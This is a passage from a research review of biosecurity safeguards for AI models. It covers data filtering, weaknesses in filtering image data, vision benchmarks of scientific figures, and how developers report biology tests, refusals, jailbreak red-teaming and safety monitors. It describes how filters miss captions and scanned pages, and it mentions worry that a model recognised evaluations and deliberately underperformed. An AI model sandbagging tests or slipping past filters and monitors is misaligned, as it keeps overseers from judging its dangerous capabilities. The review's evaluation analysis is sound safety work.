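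*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing individual tokens, rather than whole documents, becomes more effective as models grow. Effectiveness here means how much extra computation a filtered model would need to match an unfiltered one.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because a developer who wants one model with advanced virology and one without has to train both separately. Its alternative, developed with the research company AE Studio, adds a separate group of neurons for each sensitive subject. Training on virology text changes only the virology group, which the developer can delete afterwards. In models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deletion worked about as well as filtering. The team measured how well the models predicted text, not how well they did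 real tasks, and warns that some hazardous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

### What a text filter leaves in an image collection

O'Brien and colleagues trained only text models and left multimodal ones to future work. No one seems to have published an experiment that filters image-text data for hazardous science and then tests what the model knows. The claims below about figures are therefore inferred from how the filters work.

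Suppose again that growing alum crystals were dangerous, and that a developer filtered out every document with two or more terms from a list of crystal-growing vocabulary. The filter would remove a textbook chapter on the subject, along with its figures if the developer stores text and images together. But the same figures may also appear elsewhere. A photograph of the apparatus captioned "Day 4, much bigger now!" would stay in the data because the caption contains no listed term. A graph captioned "Solubility against temperature" would also stay, even with "alum" printed beside the curve, because that word is part of the image, not the text.

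Captions are also short, which matters for a rule that requires two terms. Suppose listed terms occur at random, once every 500 words on average. A text of n words then contains λ = n/500 of them on average, and the probability that it contains at least two is

P = 1 − (1 + λ)e^(−λ)

If a rule flags documents containing at least two listed terms, and those terms occur independently at a rate of one per 500 words, it would flag over 99.9% of 5,000-word papers but only about 0.08% of 20-word captions. Even if listed terms were ten times as common in captions, the rule would flag only about 6% of them. These rates are invented, and real technical terms tend to occur together, which would raise the figure for captions. But a rule that works well on papers could still miss most captions on the same subject. The classifier in O'Brien and colleagues' design would not catch the missed captions, because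 it checks only documents that the list has flagged. A developer could flag captions with a single term, but this would remove more harmless images.

A scanned page may have no machine-readable text for the keyword list to match. Even if the developer first extracts the text with software, an exact match can miss technical terms that the software misspells.

It is less clear how much a model would learn from these leftover images. Vision-language models usually learn to predict the text that goes with an image, so the labels inside a graph affect the weights only as far as they help with that prediction. For example, a model would learn little about alum from predicting the caption "Day 4, much bigger now!" The larger risk is probably from examples whose text states what the image contains, such as transcriptions of scanned pages, detailed descriptions, and questions about scientific figures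 with their answers. An ordinary text filter could catch many of these if the developer ran it on that text. A model that also learns to generate images learns to predict the images themselves, so the developer would need to filter those as well.

Filters that judge an image and its caption together already exist for other purposes. *Trust the Model* (2025) trained Qwen2-VL-2B, a small vision-language model, to score pairs for safety and for how well the caption fits the image. It kept about 3,500 high-scoring pairs out of 20,000. The evaluation measured how well the captions fit their images and how fluent they were, neither of which shows whether such a filter could find hazardous science. Someone could train a similar model on labelled scientific figures, but Chen and colleagues' experience suggests that good results on test figures would not be enough. Checking the filter properly would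 require training a model on the filtered images and asking it proxy questions.

### Adding vision to a filtered model

A developer can filter hazardous science out of all of a language model's training text and then add vision by training it on a separate set of images that nobody has filtered. The model could then learn from the images the hazardous material that the developer removed from the text.

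In text-only experiments, O'Brien and colleagues found that later training on unrelated material did not restore the missing knowledge, while later training on relevant papers restored some of it. If the same holds for images, adding vision using photographs of dogs and kitchens should not restore the knowledge. The outcome would depend on how much hazardous science the image collection contains.

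That could be a large amount in absolute terms, because the collections are so big. If one in 13,000 of the 4 trillion image and text tokens used to train Qwen2.5-VL came from the filtered subjects, the model would have seen about 300 million such tokens, as many as in O'Brien and colleagues' longest test. This compares only scale, because a model may learn less from hazardous material scattered thinly through a long training run than from the same amount in one concentrated block, and less from image tokens than from text.

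*No Safe Dose* (2026) found that image-generating models trained only on images that had passed a safety filter still produced some unsafe pictures, even when four separate judges had to agree that each image was safe. Further training on only safe images then raised the rate of unsafe pictures in every version.

This result seems to contradict the encyclopedia result, perhaps because the two studies removed different kinds of material. O'Brien and colleagues suggest, though they call the idea speculative, that filtering works well on precise facts, which a model can learn only from a small set of documents, and poorly on general tendencies such as toxic language, which don't depend on precise knowledge. Unsafe pictures are probably closer to general tendencies, since a model may be able to assemble them from harmless parts. If the suggestion is right, the image study is a weak guide to how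 well filtering removes scientific facts, but it may be a better guide to whether a model can recognise or draw equipment from familiar components.

### What developers disclose

Public statements rarely give enough detail to judge whether a developer has closed these gaps. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes the documentation for an OpenAI model with published weights. OpenAI says it filtered the training data for hazardous biosecurity knowledge by "reusing the CBRN pre-training filters from GPT-4o", where CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. GPT-4o accepts images, but the statement does not specify whether those filters covered images or only text.

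Several other developers have mentioned filtering for harmful content, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they removed it and evaluated the result. Commercial secrecy and worries about copyright lawsuits probably explain some of these omissions. Without those details, a developer's statement that it "filtered the training data" is weak evidence about what its model can recall from a figure.

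### When the prompt supplies what the filter removed

O'Brien and colleagues' open-book test showed that a filtered model can still use facts in its input. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the abstract, but they nearly matched the unfiltered model when the abstract was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that models perform best when they can draw on both the prompt and their weights.

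Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them much worse at answering from an abstract in the prompt, because the method disrupts how a model processes the topic, wherever the information comes from. The two safeguards therefore cover different weaknesses. Neither was enough when the team both trained the models further on hazardous-topic papers and put abstracts in the prompt.

These models accept only text, so nobody has run the open-book test on them with images. But a vision-language model that can read a photographed page should be able to use the page's contents much as if the user had typed them in. Filtering the training documents would not affect that ability unless it also made the model worse at reading.

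Other figures would probably help less than the abstracts did. The team asked for questions that a non-expert could answer trivially with the abstract at hand, and scientific figures seldom state their point so plainly. If a model never learned how alum's solubility changes with temperature, a labelled graph gives it the numbers, but it also needs some general chemistry to explain why crystals form as the solution cools. A broad filter might remove part of that chemistry, though a narrow one leaves it in place. If the graph has no labels, the model has to recognise the substance from the shape of the curve, which it can hardly do without the missing knowledge.

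Even so, a filtered model that can work from labelled figures and abstracts is a safety concern, because people can supply their own documents and many models can search for them. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien, who led the Deep Ignorance work, was not very worried about this because he thought someone with access to the documents could simply read them. He has since changed his mind. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* (2026), he writes that models now do far more of a user's work, and that his paper may have painted "a too rosy picture of data filtering". He considers filtering not enough on its own for models with published weights, and wants developers to find ways to stop such models from reasoning about hazardous material in the prompt as well as from learning it.

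A filtered model can still use documents it is given in a prompt, which can be useful when the model stays on the developer's own servers. *Deep Ignorance* proposes that a developer could train one filtered model and give only trusted users access to a library of sensitive documents. A biologist with access could then use the model to work with papers and figures it had never seen in training. This would protect against recall from the weights, but anyone who already had the papers could still upload them, so the developer would also have to screen what users send, including images.

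## Benchmarks that put scientific images to models

How much a model can do with a user's figures depends on how well it reads them. Several teams have tested how well models read scientific images, and even recent models do badly on pictures from ordinary laboratory work. But the scores depend on recognition, reasoning and guessing as well as recall, so they are only indirect evidence of what a model has stored.

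### Reading images from the laboratory

In *VIALS*, Lau, Udumulla and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 161 tasks built around images that life scientists use at work, including gels, plots of cell populations, evolutionary trees, maps of plasmids (small rings of DNA), and drawings of molecules. Of the 31 contributors, 87% had doctoral-level training. Some images were unpublished experimental data, some came from open-access papers, and the contributors generated others with scientific software. At least one other expert then did each task without seeing the reference answer. The team kept a task only if the answers agreed or the experts reached a consensus in a later review.

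The models answered in their own words, and another model compared each answer with the reference. Its verdicts matched those of human graders in 99.9% of 4,685 cases. The best models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, both averaged 26.5% over three attempts. Every model got all three attempts right on fewer than 17% of the tasks. Lau and colleagues say that specialists find the tasks straightforward, but they give no human score for comparison. Such a score would almost necessarily be close to 100%, because they kept only tasks on which experts could agree.

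The highest score varied by field, from 43.5% on evolutionary trees to 21.7% on counting cells and similar objects. It was 38.1% on plasmid maps and 30% to 33% on gels, cell-population plots, molecules and protein structures. Each of these fields has only 20 to 23 tasks, so the order is approximate. The leading model also changed from field to field. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 did best on plasmid maps and protein structures but scored 2.9% on counting.

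Lau and colleagues had a language model sort the errors into seven categories to find out why the models failed. Between 83% and 93% of each model's errors involved reading the image, such as miscounting or picking the wrong value, while only 2.3% to 6.4% involved applying a wrong scientific principle. These figures do not show that the models had the scientific knowledge and only misread the images, because the categories do not separate misreading from missing knowledge. The model that sorted the errors was not given the images, and its instructions described several of the reading errors as gaps in knowledge. For instance, they defined a counting error as not knowing which objects to count under the rules of the experiment.

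In a second experiment, which gives better evidence, the team let the models write and run code to crop, enlarge and measure the images, without internet access. The table shows the results for seven models run in the same software.

| Model | Image only (%) | With code tools (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 24.4 | 65.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 20.9 | 64.2 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 26.5 | 60.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 20.5 | 45.8 |
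| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.5 | 40.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.5 | 35.2 |
| GLM-4.6V | 10.8 | 7.0 |

The tools could process images and do calculations but could not look up biology, so any facts the models needed for the additional correct answers must already have been in their weights. A tester who took Claude Opus 5's first score as a measure of its knowledge would have missed well over half of what the model could do. Some of the gain may come from longer reasoning, because the runs with tools used at least ten times as many tokens.

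Even the higher scores are little evidence of recall, because the contributors wrote questions that a scientist could answer by interpreting the image with their expertise. The tasks therefore resemble the open-book condition in *Deep Ignorance*. Lau and colleagues contrast them with image questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a broad collection of expert-level questions, some of which use the picture mainly to identify a subject. One shows an organism photographed in a national park and asks for the length of one of its proteins. Lau and colleagues reasonably consider this remote from laboratory work, but a test of removed knowledge needs questions like this, in which the picture identifies the subject but doesn't contain the answer.

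In a larger benchmark, missing facts seem to matter more. *Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on 1,116 questions in chemistry, biology and materials science. The best, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, scored 54.9%. The team then let eleven models search the web and ten of those also run code. Of the 706 corrected answers that the team attributed to particular uses of these tools, 48.2% came from looking up facts and 37.3% from analysing the image with code. The models had apparently failed to recall many of the facts they needed, although some searches may only have confirmed facts that a model partly recalled.

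Safeguards can lower these scores too. Lau and colleagues could not evaluate Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because its safeguards blocked most of their requests. In Han and colleagues' test, Claude models declined to answer some biochemistry questions involving viruses, and the team counted these refusals as wrong answers.

### Broad groups and exact names

To recall knowledge from an image, a model must first recognize what the image shows, and its success with living things depends heavily on how precisely it must identify them.

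Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, built Bio-VQA, a benchmark of 1.86 million questions. Its largest part uses 100,000 photographs from ten groups of organisms. Models are asked to name each organism at successive levels of classification, from the phylum (a broad group, such as animals with a backbone and their close relatives) down to the species' scientific name. The team tested 18 models with published weights, none larger than 38.4 billion parameters, and told them to answer without written reasoning.

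The table compares the models' average accuracy with the score from always giving the most common answer and with the score of BioCLIP-2, a specialist program for identifying organisms.

| Level | Average of 18 models (%) | Most common answer (%) | BioCLIP-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phylum | 72.5 | 50.0 | 92.5 |
| Class | 54.5 | 10.0 | 87.4 |
| Order | 54.1 | 11.1 | 82.1 |
| Family | 38.2 | 6.0 | 77.5 |
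| Genus | 24.7 | 3.5 | 69.1 |
| Scientific name | 12.3 | 0.1 | 54.4 |

Accuracy in the last row is about a sixth of that in the first. The phylum score is also less impressive than it looks, because half the photographs show members of a single phylum, and three of the models did worse than they would have by always naming it. BioCLIP-2 was trained on the collection that supplied these photographs and chose from a fixed list of names, but its scores still show that many of the photographs contain enough detail for a much more exact identification.

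Larger models did better mainly at the broad taxonomic levels. From the 8-billion-parameter version of InternVL3 to the 38-billion-parameter version, accuracy rose 18.7 points for class but only 6.5 for scientific name. Rayeed and colleagues did not test proprietary models or models that reason before answering, so the largest current systems may do better.

The form of the question made an even greater difference. The models were right 3.9% of the time when they had to supply an organism's common name and 64.5% of the time when they chose from four names for the same photographs. Rayeed and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but cannot retrieve it without a prompt.

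That is probably true of some answers, but the gap overstates how many. Correcting for blind guesses lowers the 64.5% to about 53%. The team also drew the wrong options at random from the same class, so a model shown a duck might only have to tell it from an owl, a finch and a heron, which doesn't require knowing the species. Scoring may have lowered the other figure by rejecting valid common names, since many species have several. The models gave the correct scientific name three times as often as the correct common name, which would otherwise be odd.

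To test whether a model recalls a fact from a picture, testers must decide how strictly to check recognition. Requiring the model to name the species unaided will discard most questions about less familiar organisms, while letting it choose from a list will admit cases in which it has recognized only that the picture shows a bird. The right standard depends on the fact, because a model can recall how many legs an animal has after recognizing it as a beetle, but must identify the species to recall where it lives.

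Another part of Bio-VQA shows that models can rely on memory when they should use the picture. Rayeed and colleagues asked models for the length and width of beetles' wing cases in photographs that included a scale bar. Fifteen of the 18 models did worse than a rule that gave every beetle the same length and the same width. Their answers used the right units but varied too little, and the team infers that the models recalled typical sizes instead of measuring. Han and colleagues found a similar problem in their benchmark, where prior knowledge overriding the image accounted for a median of 21.5% of each model's errors.

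### Answering without the image

A model can also answer correctly from memory, so its benchmark score may include questions it answered without using the image. Several teams have measured this by asking the same questions without the images.

Han and colleagues did so for all 28 models. Accuracy fell by 14.5 percentage points on average, from about 35.5% to 21%. Some of the remaining correct answers were presumably lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, although the team had already removed or revised questions that it found answerable from the text alone. The models pointed out that necessary visual evidence was missing and declined to give a concrete answer in only 9.2% of their replies.

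*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger share in four models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Across six benchmarks, the models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their accuracy without any images or video. They often described the missing picture in detail, and their reasoning looked the same as when they had a real one. Testers therefore can't rely on a model's written reasoning to check whether it used the image.

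One of the six benchmarks covers microscopy, so it is the closest to the laboratory images above. It has 1,042 five-option multiple-choice questions. Without the images, Gemini 3 Pro answered 335 correctly, GPT-5.1 answered 456 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 468. Random guessing would get about 208 right. After the same correction for guessing as before, the models could answer about 15% to 31% of the questions from the wording and stored knowledge.

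Asadi and colleagues propose discarding every question that any of the tested models answers correctly without its image. On the microscopy benchmark, this left only 240 questions. It is a strict rule, because it also discards questions that a model got right by luck. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one of them would be right on

1 − (4/5)³ ≈ 49%

of the questions, even if the wording gave nothing away. The rule also tends to keep questions whose wording points towards a wrong answer. That may be why GPT-5.1, with the images restored, scored just 15.4% on the remaining questions, which is below chance. Asadi and colleagues accept that scores on the reduced set are useful only for comparing the models that took part in the cleaning.

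The same problem affects a count in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026). The paper counts 2,190 of 4,751 image questions (46%) that at least one of five models answered correctly without the image. The set includes 536 yes-or-no questions, and if five models guessed independently, at least one would be right on 97% of those. A better estimate would come from asking each question several times, with the options in a different order each time, and counting only the questions that a model gets right more often than it would by chance.

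The wording of the request also affects how well models do. GPT-5.1 usually did worse when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they sent the question without the image or any explanation. Benchmark designers often use the first method. *MicroVQA* (2025), the paper that introduced the microscopy questions, told models to ignore any mention of an image and try their best. If Asadi and colleagues are right, that check misses some of the questions that models can answer without the image.

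*MicroVQA* also argues against automatically discarding questions that a model can guess without the image. Someone asked for the colour of the grass in a photograph can guess "green" without looking, but the grass might be brown, so looking is still the proper way to answer. A question that a model can guess may therefore still test its visual perception. This argument is weaker for a test of recall, because the tester needs to know which input prompted the model to recall the fact.

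*KMMMU* (2026), a Korean multidisciplinary benchmark, gives some idea of how models answer image-based questions without seeing the image. Its developers read 60 questions that GPT-5 Mini had answered correctly without the image. In some, the text gave most of the necessary conditions. In others, the model could eliminate options, reconstruct the answer from a standard type of diagram, or rely on general subject knowledge.

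These questions could mislead someone testing a model after unlearning. Suppose a developer removes a fact using text alone, and a tester then asks for it with a picture and a sentence that happens to identify the subject. The model may fail to answer because the removal worked on the sentence's wording. The tester would conclude that the removal had carried over to images, although the model might still recall the fact if the wording with the picture revealed less.

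Test designers can avoid much of this reliance on wording. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), models scored 34 to 61 percentage points lower on even the easiest form of each question when the researchers removed the image. The researchers, who had generated the questions from the images, found no sizeable group that models could answer from text alone. However, the benchmark does not test hazardous science.

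### Leaving out the image questions

A developer can also avoid images by using only the written part of a mixed benchmark. The best-documented case involves the Virology Capabilities Test, or VCT, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (Ho and Berg, 2025) describes the test as covering practical troubleshooting in virology laboratories, often with both text and images. Its writers aimed for questions whose answers are not online. Ho and Berg consider it much more informative about real risk than WMDP, whose questions they compare to a science quiz.

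According to *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of reasoning models, the original version had 322 questions. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, outperforming 94% of the experts.

The version released in July 2026 has 279 questions. Reflection AI tested its Beam model and twelve others on only the 107 questions that need no image, leaving out the other 172 (62% of the test). Each question lists four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects every correct statement and no others. Deciding each statement by coin toss would give the right answer at most one time in 16, so guessing can explain little of a high score. Beam scored 52%, while human experts scored 21.1% on the same text-only subset. GLM-5.2 scored highest, at 56.4%. With so few questions, each model's score is uncertain by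 about five points, so the ranking near the top is unreliable.

Reflection AI states plainly that its results "should not be interpreted as performance on the complete multimodal benchmark". Simple arithmetic shows how much the missing questions could matter:

score on whole test = (107 × text score + 172 × image score) / 279

A model that scores 52% on the text questions could score anywhere from 20% on the whole test, if it failed every image question, to 82%, if it answered them all correctly. If its score on the image questions were half its text score, its overall score would be 36%. The text score alone is not enough to determine the overall score.

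Several of the comparison models accept images, so testers could ask them the omitted image questions. One is Kimi K3, which scored 50.5% on the written subset. In VIALS, code tools raised its accuracy from 20.9% to 64.2%, which suggests that its score on the image questions would also depend heavily on whether it had such tools. The two benchmarks cover different material, so the VIALS results do not predict that score, but they are a reason to ask the image questions both with and without code tools.

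Reflection AI also ran the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting with human pathogens. It used all 100 text-only questions in the July 2026 release. Beam scored 61%, the highest of the 13 models, and the lowest score was 48.3%. The human reference is 31%, which SecureBio describes as above the median for expert biologists answering questions in their own areas. This reference differs from the average used for VCT, so the two tests' margins over human experts are not directly comparable. Counting two further tests of general biology, Reflection AI used 503 questions to measure biological knowledge, and none included an image.

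The written questions may be enough to compare models that have had no knowledge removed, or to follow progress over time. *Reasoning4Sciences* cites an evaluation of 27 models on eight biology benchmarks, including the written part of VCT, and reports that text-only subsets already show the main trends. That is plausible, since models that know more virology should tend to do better on both written and image questions. But the finding doesn't support using the written part to check whether knowledge has been removed, because text-only removal in UNLINK-VL carried over poorly to pictures.

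Ho and Berg argue that a poor score on biology benchmarks is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but that a good score is ambiguous because the questions leave out much of real laboratory work. A poor score is less reassuring when the questions use images, because a model that fails to read a photograph may succeed after enlarging it or after the user describes it. A tester can check for this by repeating each failed question with an accurate written description in place of the image. If the model then answers correctly, the image was the obstacle, and the description may have supplied the missing detail or the name the model needed to recall the fact.

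## What developers and institutes report about released models

Developers usually publish a system card or safety report with a major model, describing the tests they ran and the safeguards they added. Outside testers such as SecureBio also publish reports. These documents are the main public evidence about the models people use. The tests include images, chiefly in the Virology Capabilities Test, but the published scores combine its written and image questions, so they do not directly show whether a picture elicits knowledge that a written question does not.

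### One virology test with images

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the company's flagship model High in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. OpenAI bases the rating mainly on four tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, and mentions images in its description of only one.

| Test | Questions | Images mentioned | Score (%) | Score with refusals counted as correct (%) | OpenAI's threshold (%) |
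|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | In some questions | 55.8 | 63.1 | 31 |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 | No | 41.4 | 45.4 | 54 |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | No | 63.3 | 90.0 | 80 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | No | 48.4 | 63.5 | 36.4 |

The thresholds are based on how human experts performed. OpenAI also ran four tests for the higher Critical level, which concerns helping experts develop new threats. Those tests use protein sequences, genomes and laboratory measurements, and OpenAI does not mention images when describing them.

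Astra's virology score of 55.8% covers all 322 questions, with no separate figure for those with images. If 62% of the questions need an image, as in the July 2026 version, the arithmetic used earlier for Reflection AI's Beam puts Astra's image score between 28%, if it answered every text-only question correctly, and 90%, if it answered none of them correctly. Even 28% is above the 22.1% that virologists averaged on the whole test, so Astra can probably answer a fair number of the image questions. But the range is too wide to show whether it does better or worse with images than with text alone.

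OpenAI used to be more explicit about input types. In its GPT-4o system card, it said that most of its tests for severe risks focused on text and vision, depending on the risk, and that it would indicate which throughout the document.

The virology test appears in the Astra card as "Multimodal troubleshooting virology". Eight weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) had a section on "Multi-select Virology Troubleshooting" instead. The heading alone does not show whether the new name simply describes the answer format or means that OpenAI left out the images.

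OpenAI's newest tests put more weight on research ability than on troubleshooting. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's descriptions of three. In the first, the model estimates the probability that an unpublished experiment supports a given hypothesis, in the second it develops new methods for prediction tasks in computational biology, and in the third it carries out a simulated laboratory workflow. The quoted descriptions do not mention images.

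SecureBio also runs its virology test on models before release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) labels the results chart "full set, multimodal", so the test included the image questions. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61%, roughly three points more than GPT-6 Astra. It also scored about 61% on an updated version of the test that SecureBio describes as more resistant to shortcuts. The similar scores suggest that shortcuts did not greatly inflate the original result, although SecureBio does not specify in its summary whether answering without looking at the image counts as a shortcut. Like OpenAI's card, the summary gives a single score for each version of the test.

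### How refusals change the scores

The published biology scores also depend on how testers treat refusals. OpenAI counts them as correct answers to calculate an upper limit on what the model knows, while SecureBio excludes refused questions.

The difference matters even for the virology test, where Astra refused few questions. The two OpenAI scores differ by 7.3 percentage points, so that is the share it refused. Leaving those questions out would give

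55.8 / (100 − 7.3) ≈ 60%

The same answers therefore score 56%, 60% or 63%. SecureBio itself measured 57.8% on a pre-release version of the model.

The range is much wider for the 60 questions on tacit knowledge, where Astra got 38 right, or 54 with refusals counted as correct. OpenAI later released a version that helps to narrow this range. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra but refuses less, and that OpenAI gives it only to approved organisations. It refused 9.4% of the questions in a biological risk test that OpenAI developed with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, compared with 29.2% for Astra. It scored 78.3%, or 85.0% with refusals counted as correct.

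These figures correspond to 47 and 51 of 60 questions. Because the two models have identical weights, at least nine of the extra correct answers presumably came from knowledge that Astra had but did not provide. Astra's upper limit was also too high, since Rosalind would have reached only 51 even if it had answered every refused question correctly. The weights therefore probably support a score between 78% and 85%, well above Astra's plain score and somewhat below its adjusted score.

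This comparison comes closer than anything else in these reports to separating refusal from missing knowledge in a released model. OpenAI could make it separately for written and image questions. A model might refuse a question that names a dangerous subject but answer when the subject appears only in a picture. Counting refusals as correct would then raise the written score more than the image score, and a single combined adjustment would hide the difference.

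Web access can also distort a measure of recall, because an answer that a model looked up is not evidence that it was stored in the model's weights. On 30 October, OpenAI corrected one of SecureBio's results for Astra, on a test of specialised biology, from 61.6% to 59.2%. Infobae reports that web search was switched on in the original run but not in the runs of the comparison models.

Models may also recognise a test and behave differently. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator thezvi reports that the newer model showed more signs of recognising evaluations and scored slightly lower on the tests for the High level. He worries that it may have underperformed on purpose, but gives no direct evidence. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform without detection when researchers pushed it to do so. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of missing knowledge than it would be for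 an older model.

### Safeguards and red-teaming

The Astra card includes an image refusal test, separate from its biology tests. OpenAI sent the model prohibited requests that combined text and images and measured how often its responses were safe. The company reports a general improvement over its previous model. Its discussion of the results for Astra and two smaller models mentions hateful and erotic content, but not biology.

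OpenAI tested biology refusals on prompts from synthetic data, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and real use. Astra scored 0.998 out of 1 for safe responses to the most severe requests and 0.970 for dual-use requests, which could serve either research or harm. It scored 0.978 for not refusing harmless requests. OpenAI does not say whether any of these prompts contained an image.

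Its description of the biology jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get around refusal training, also does not mention images. Astra refused 97.3% of the high-risk biology prompts in one fixed set, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8%. The gap exaggerates the improvement in ordinary use, because OpenAI chose prompts designed to defeat its earlier models. It also shows how much a refusal rate depends on the choice of prompts, so a rate measured with text may not apply to images.

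Automatic monitors back up Astra's refusals. A fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model, trained to reason about OpenAI's safety rules, decides whether to block the response. Some of the classifiers read Astra's internal activations instead of its words.

An activation classifier could in principle detect a subject that appears only in a picture, because it monitors the model after the image has entered the network, but its reliability would need testing. In the recall experiments, some models processed names and pictures in similar layers and others did not, so a classifier trained on written requests might work better for some models than others. OpenAI reports testing its monitors on difficult cases from real use, internal investigations and synthetic data, but does not specify whether the inputs were text,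 images or both.

For the red-teaming, OpenAI ran automated searches for jailbreaks, and four private organisations, which it does not name, looked for more. The four were told which safeguard had blocked a request, and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. SecureBio tested biology refusals separately. OpenAI does not say whether any of these groups used images.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also contributed to the card. The sections under its name cover alignment (whether the model pursues its intended goals) and monitorability (whether people can follow its reasoning). OpenAI credits the outside biology tests to SecureBio. The institute may have done biology work that OpenAI did not publish, but its part in the card provides no evidence about recall from images.

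For its refusal test, SecureBio used BioTIER, a set of 542 prompts written by specialists. Astra refused 82.9% of the prompts SecureBio believes a model should refuse and answered 95.3% of the harmless ones. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes three tiers of prompts, ranging from harmless biology, which SecureBio thinks everyone should have access to, to topics it thinks should be restricted. The paper explains the tiers by subject and does not mention images.

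SecureBio now repeats the test regularly because it found that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. In early November, the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. Refusal rates can also change during development. On one hazardous task, SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its classifiers switched off refused only 2.1% of requests, although earlier models had refused all of them. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout.

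A single test of refusals with images would therefore soon be out of date. Experiments by Balaji and colleagues suggest that refusals trained on text can carry over to images when a request is recognisably harmful, but the experiments provide little evidence about harmless-looking proxy questions.

### Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI

Anthropic has used the same virology test for several generations of Claude. *System card*, a summary of its 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, lists "multimodal virology" alongside trials with people, expert red-teaming and other biology tests. *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives scores of 57.4% for that model and 48.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. As with OpenAI, the summary gives one score for each model.

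The test is the closest thing developers have to a common measure of how well models answer biology questions with images. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* quotes an Anthropic report that describes it as "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum", an industry body for AI safety. If these labs published separate scores for written and image questions, readers could compare their models without a new test.

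Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, could help with known chemical or biological weapons but had not reached the company's threshold for new ones. Anthropic kept the same level of protection as for Claude Opus 4.8. The conclusion combines many kinds of evidence, so it is not a finding about images specifically.

Anthropic may also be able to separate refusals from missing knowledge by comparing two of its newer products, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos has fewer restrictions on biology and is available only to verified organisations. Fable accepts images, so Anthropic could ask both versions the same questions in words and in pictures. A comparison of Astra and Rosalind would also allow this.

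In June 2025, Ho and Berg of the research institute Epoch AI reviewed the reports of eight developers, the broadest comparison that includes Google, Meta and xAI. They found that Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta's on Llama 4 described less biology testing than OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports. To their knowledge, xAI had not published whether it had done any. The review predates these companies' current models, so it cannot show how the companies now test models with images. Meta, for instance, has since published a preparedness report on Code World Model that includes its own biology tests.

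Outside institutes also test abilities that have little to do with images. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, tested seven models on questions about specialised biology software and on operating two programs. Many models scored around 80% when asked which software performs a given function, but did worse when the question described a realistic research scenario. Models with unpublished weights often declined questions that involved some risk. The report counts both refusals by the model and blocks by an external filter as "denials", which is sensible for describing what a user gets, but does not show which safeguard responded.

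### Epoch AI's critique

Ho and Berg mainly asked whether such reports provide strong evidence that language models can help amateurs develop biological weapons. They concluded that the reports do not, although they thought Anthropic was largely right to add protections for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution.

One problem was that developers relied heavily on benchmarks, which made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models were quickly reaching the top of the scale on most public benchmarks, though not on the virology test. LAB-Bench, another common benchmark, has a section on interpreting scientific figures, but Ho and Berg point out that its designers chose the questions to measure useful research skills rather than for their relevance to weapons.

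Part of this criticism still holds. OpenAI says that two of its four tests for the High level may have reached their limit and that it is considering retiring them. GPT-6.2 Astra's 61% on the virology test leaves more room for improvement but is already almost three times the experts' average. A higher score would therefore add little evidence on whether models outperform experts on this kind of question.

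Ho and Berg also criticised how little developers disclose about their other tests. In one trial, people using only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic set its threshold for significant additional risk at five times that score, or 125%. The company had not explained whether a score could exceed 100%. Some secrecy is reasonable because details of a weapons test could be dangerous, but Ho and Berg argue that this cannot explain every omission, since knowing the range of possible scores would give an attacker little help. They add that companies have an incentive to test or report too little, which is a reason to trust outside testers more.

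Publishing the number of image questions in a test, or the score on them, would likewise disclose nothing about how to make a weapon.

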